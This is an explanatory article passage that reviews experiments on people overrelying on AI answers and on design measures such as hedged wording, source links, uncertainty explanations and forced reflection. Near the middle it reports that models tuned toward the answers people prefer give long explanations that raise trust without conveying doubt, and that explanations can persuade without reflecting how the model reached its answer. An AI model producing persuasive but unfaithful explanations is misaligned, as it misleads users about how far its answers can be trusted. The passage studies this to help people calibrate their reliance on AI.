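Whether it was sensible for participants to decline less often when they had AI depends on what they had reason to believe, and nobody had told them that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. The fact that the AI was usually wrong therefore doesn't rule out sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it does. Someone who expected the AI to be right 80% of the time would have expected to win 36 cents by copying its answers to all six questions, but paid participants with AI lost about that much.

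The same behaviour would have worked well with a better model. In July 2026 the researchers put their questions to some newer systems. By their answer key, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six right, missing only the question about Monica's vehicle. A paid participant who copied either system would have won 40 cents. An average confidence of 76 out of 100, far too high for an accuracy of 10%, would have been slightly too low.

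In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to the AI also got more puzzles right on average, about 51% compared with 46% for people without it, even though the AI was wrong about half the time. At the rates they found, access would improve accuracy as long as the AI was right more than 36% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, people with access would get about 67% of the puzzles right. The researchers write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better source may be the best policy.

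Whether people who follow a wrong AI are overrelying on it or just unlucky depends on what evidence they had and how easily they could have got more. By that standard, some of the behaviour in these experiments is hard to defend. Anyone can check an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle in a few seconds by adding up the prices. In the third puzzle experiment, the participants who got payment and feedback missed out on money when they were wrong and could see that the AI kept making mistakes, but they still followed most of its errors. The radiologists could examine the mammograms themselves.

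It is harder to say whether participants should have trusted the AI on the film questions. They had no quick way to check its answers within the survey, but they also had no record of its accuracy on obscure visual details, and many people know that chatbots invent things. Someone with no memory of the film had little to lose by using the AI's answer when no money was at stake, but a participant who clearly remembered a red and white uniform had good evidence against an AI that described a yellow one, and should have kept their own answer.

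Researchers could distinguish sensible deference from overreliance more clearly by showing participants the AI's track record on each kind of question and varying how good that record was. People who defer sensibly would follow the AI often where its record was strong and rarely where it was weak, while people who overrely would follow it about equally often in both cases.

Such an experiment would also have to include many right answers from the AI, because a test in which the AI is nearly always wrong can't detect underreliance. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists and the quiz teams with AI partners both relied too little on the AI. Someone who refused on principle to use AI would have avoided the losses it caused in the film experiments, but would also have missed a gain of about 25 percentage points in accuracy on the puzzles when the assistant was right.

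## Changing how AI answers are shown to reduce overreliance

Paying people for accuracy made them somewhat more careful in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, but ordinary users aren't paid for accuracy. Developers can instead change what users see, for example by adding a hedge, an explanation or a link to a source. They can also make users stop and think before accepting an answer.

Any of these measures could reduce overreliance just by making people trust the system less. Users who followed a warning to ignore every answer would never accept a wrong one, but they would also get no benefit from the right ones. A useful measure makes people reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, so researchers have to count both the wrong answers people accept and the right answers they reject.

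### Hedged wording

People rely much more on answers that sound certain. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on answers beginning "I am certain it's" 96% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges also make people more accurate. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was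 wrong.

| What participants saw | Got it right when the AI was right | Got it right when the AI was wrong | Got it right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |

With yes-or-no questions, anyone who answers wrongly when the AI is wrong has agreed with it, so the rate of wrong answers in those cases measures overreliance. First-person hedges cut it from 67% to 52% without increasing underreliance. The overall improvement from impersonal hedges was smaller and could have been due to chance. People without AI still did best, but the AI was wrong half the time, so this is weak evidence about better systems. At the rates in the table, an AI without hedges would improve people's accuracy if it were right more than about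 75% of the time, and an AI with first-person hedges would do so if it were right more than about 58% of the time.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges. If users abandon a good system because it sounds unsure, they no longer benefit from its correct answers.

#### Where the hedges fall

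Hedges can lead people to reject more of an AI's right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. Within the group that saw impersonal hedges, people agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, but their accuracy hardly differed, at 69.4% and 70.3%. A hedge lowered their accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong.

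Suppose people respond in the same way to an AI that is right on 800 of 1,000 questions.

| Answers with a hedge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Questions the user gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134 | 42 | 824 |
| All 1,000 | 104 | 135 | 761 |
| Only the 200 wrong ones | 104 | 42 | 854 |

A hedge on every answer prevents 30 cases of overreliance but adds 93 cases of underreliance, so users get 63 fewer questions right. Counting only overreliance would make this look like a success. The same hedge helps if it appears only on wrong answers.

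No real system can hedge that precisely, but it doesn't need to. The hedge raises a user's chance of being right by 15.2 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 11.7 points when the AI is right. If *q* is the chance that a hedged answer is wrong, hedging improves accuracy when

15.2*q* > 11.7(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above about 43%. The imaginary assistant described earlier, whose hedged answers were wrong about 42% of the time, would just miss this threshold. For first-person hedges the threshold is around 30%, because they made people reject fewer right answers. In practice, people who saw a hedge on every answer might also stop noticing it.

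A developer who wants to add hedges needs to know how often the hedged answers will be wrong. Any choice of wording can help only to the extent that the system is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

#### Hedges in different languages

Translating a hedge may change its effect. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked three language models to answer exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and to say how sure they were. The best of the three, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was wrong in 11% of its strongly worded answers in English and 18% of those in Mandarin.

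The researchers then tested how people respond to such wording in four of the languages. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak expressions in it. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each language other than English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

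GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but this may not protect Japanese users. The same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, probably because Japanese speakers hedge so often that a hedge means less. A developer who tested a warning only in English could badly overestimate how well it would work in Japan.

Rathi and colleagues calculate an "overreliance risk" by multiplying how often people rely on strongly worded answers by how often those answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, the risk is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation leaves out underreliance. If GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time on the geography questions too, people who looked up a third of them would mostly be checking correct answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, 70% of strongly worded Japanese answers were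 wrong, so relying on 79% of them would clearly be a mistake.

### What people infer from an explanation

Most chatbots explain their answers, and users may use the explanation to judge how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how accurate these judgments are. They showed participants answers and explanations from older OpenAI and Google models and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which participants could not see.

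People tended to overestimate how accurate the models were on multiple-choice questions and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. That confidence contained information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations did not convey it.

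In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Other versions gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling which answers were right. Their AUROC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem, because developers adjust models to produce answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones.

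The experiment also varied how sure the explanations sounded. To simulate a model that conveys its internal confidence accurately, the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match that confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with the models' ordinary explanations.

But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to improve on the AI. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when they disagreed with the AI, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful can help people who are able to check it or leave the question open, but it doesn't help those who have to answer and have no better source. Kim and colleagues let participants search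 the web, and people who saw first-person hedges reported doing so for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compares the effects of explanations and links to sources. In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, half of them wrong. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both, or neither.

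| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources worked better, since people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

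The best design still depends on how reliable the AI is. If it is right half the time, as in the experiment, people get about 53% of the questions right with sources alone and 52% with both sources and explanations. If it were right 90% of the time and people responded in the same way, they would get about 69% right with sources alone and 74% with both. Explanations encourage people to accept wrong answers, but this matters less when the AI gives few wrong answers.

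#### Opening the sources

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and participants opened one in only about a quarter of the cases with sources. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who saw the links but didn't open any. The people who clicked may also have been more careful in general. Even so, most of them agreed with the wrong answer after opening a page that probably contradicted it.

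Links also made people more confident in their answers, including when the AI was wrong. Some participants wrote that just having sources made an answer more credible. The sources in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A chatbot that attached irrelevant links could seem just as credible without giving users a way to find its mistakes.

#### Noticing contradictions

Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the AI answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million, about half of the 430 million it gave for South America. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

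The contradictions arose by chance on three particular questions, so the questions may explain some of the difference. Developers also can't deliberately add contradictions as a warning, because they would have to know which answers were wrong. As models get better at writing consistent explanations, contradictions may become rarer even in wrong answers.

### Evidence beside the answer

People may look at evidence more often if they don't have to leave the page. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check with an AI that judged each one true or false. The AI was right on half of them. Participants could click to open two documents on the same screen. For each claim, they chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

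The researchers also tested whether explaining why an AI is uncertain helps. One group saw explanations of the AI's certainty, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted. Another saw ordinary explanations of the verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
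|---|---|---|
| Of the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

People who read about the AI's uncertainty relied on fewer of its wrong verdicts, but also on fewer of its right ones. None of these differences between groups was statistically significant, so the experiment provides no good evidence that explaining uncertainty helps. Some participants found the explanations confusing.

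All three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. They also opened the evidence far more often than people opened links in the earlier experiment. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The easy access probably contributed to these results, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. Choosing "do more research" also had no downside for participants, whereas a busy user would have to do the research.

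People may rely on explanations in place of some of their own checking. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Skipping documents saves time if the explanation is accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes this study, Sun (2026) warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

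The percentages also influenced people, who used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. Because the researchers had made certainty unrelated to correctness, being more cautious about low-certainty verdicts could not help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, just as randomly placed hedges could not.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

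Designers can also slow users down with interruptions called cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a required pause can prevent a hasty decision. A common version in AI systems makes people give their own answer before they see the AI's. This also gives them an independent opinion to compare with the AI's, which is useful if they know something about the subject.

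The best-known test is a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos. It found that forcing people to think about the AI's suggestions reduced overreliance significantly more than just explaining them, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). But people often found the most effective ways of doing this frustrating or cumbersome.

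Ghosh and colleagues tested forced reflection with a language model that helped 214 people with writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. The AI produced a draft and a plan of the steps it would take. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan. Others had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

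Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both exercises may have been no better, or even worse, so more reflection may not always help. The study focused on overreliance, effort and people's opinions of the exercises, rather than on whether people also rejected good drafts, which an exercise in looking for faults could easily cause.

Encouraging people to challenge a chatbot may not be enough to reduce overreliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* describes a small preliminary study in which 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again with suggested prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases and switched from a wrong answer to a right one in the other three. Their confidence fell in eight cases and rose in 19, partly because some of them saw ChatGPT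 repeat itself.

A forced pause also takes time on every answer, including the correct ones. If it lasts 20 seconds and the system is wrong once in 50 answers, users wait about 17 minutes for each error they have a chance to catch. This would be reasonable for citations in a legal brief, but not for shop opening hours. Developers could save users time by pausing only when the system is likely to be wrong, but they would first need a way to tell when that is, just as they do when deciding which answers to hedge.

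Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends hedged wording. But it warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises developers to test them with the system's actual users. Those tests should measure what people do as well as what they like. Ghosh and colleagues' participants found imagining a different step more helpful, although looking for assumptions had worked better.
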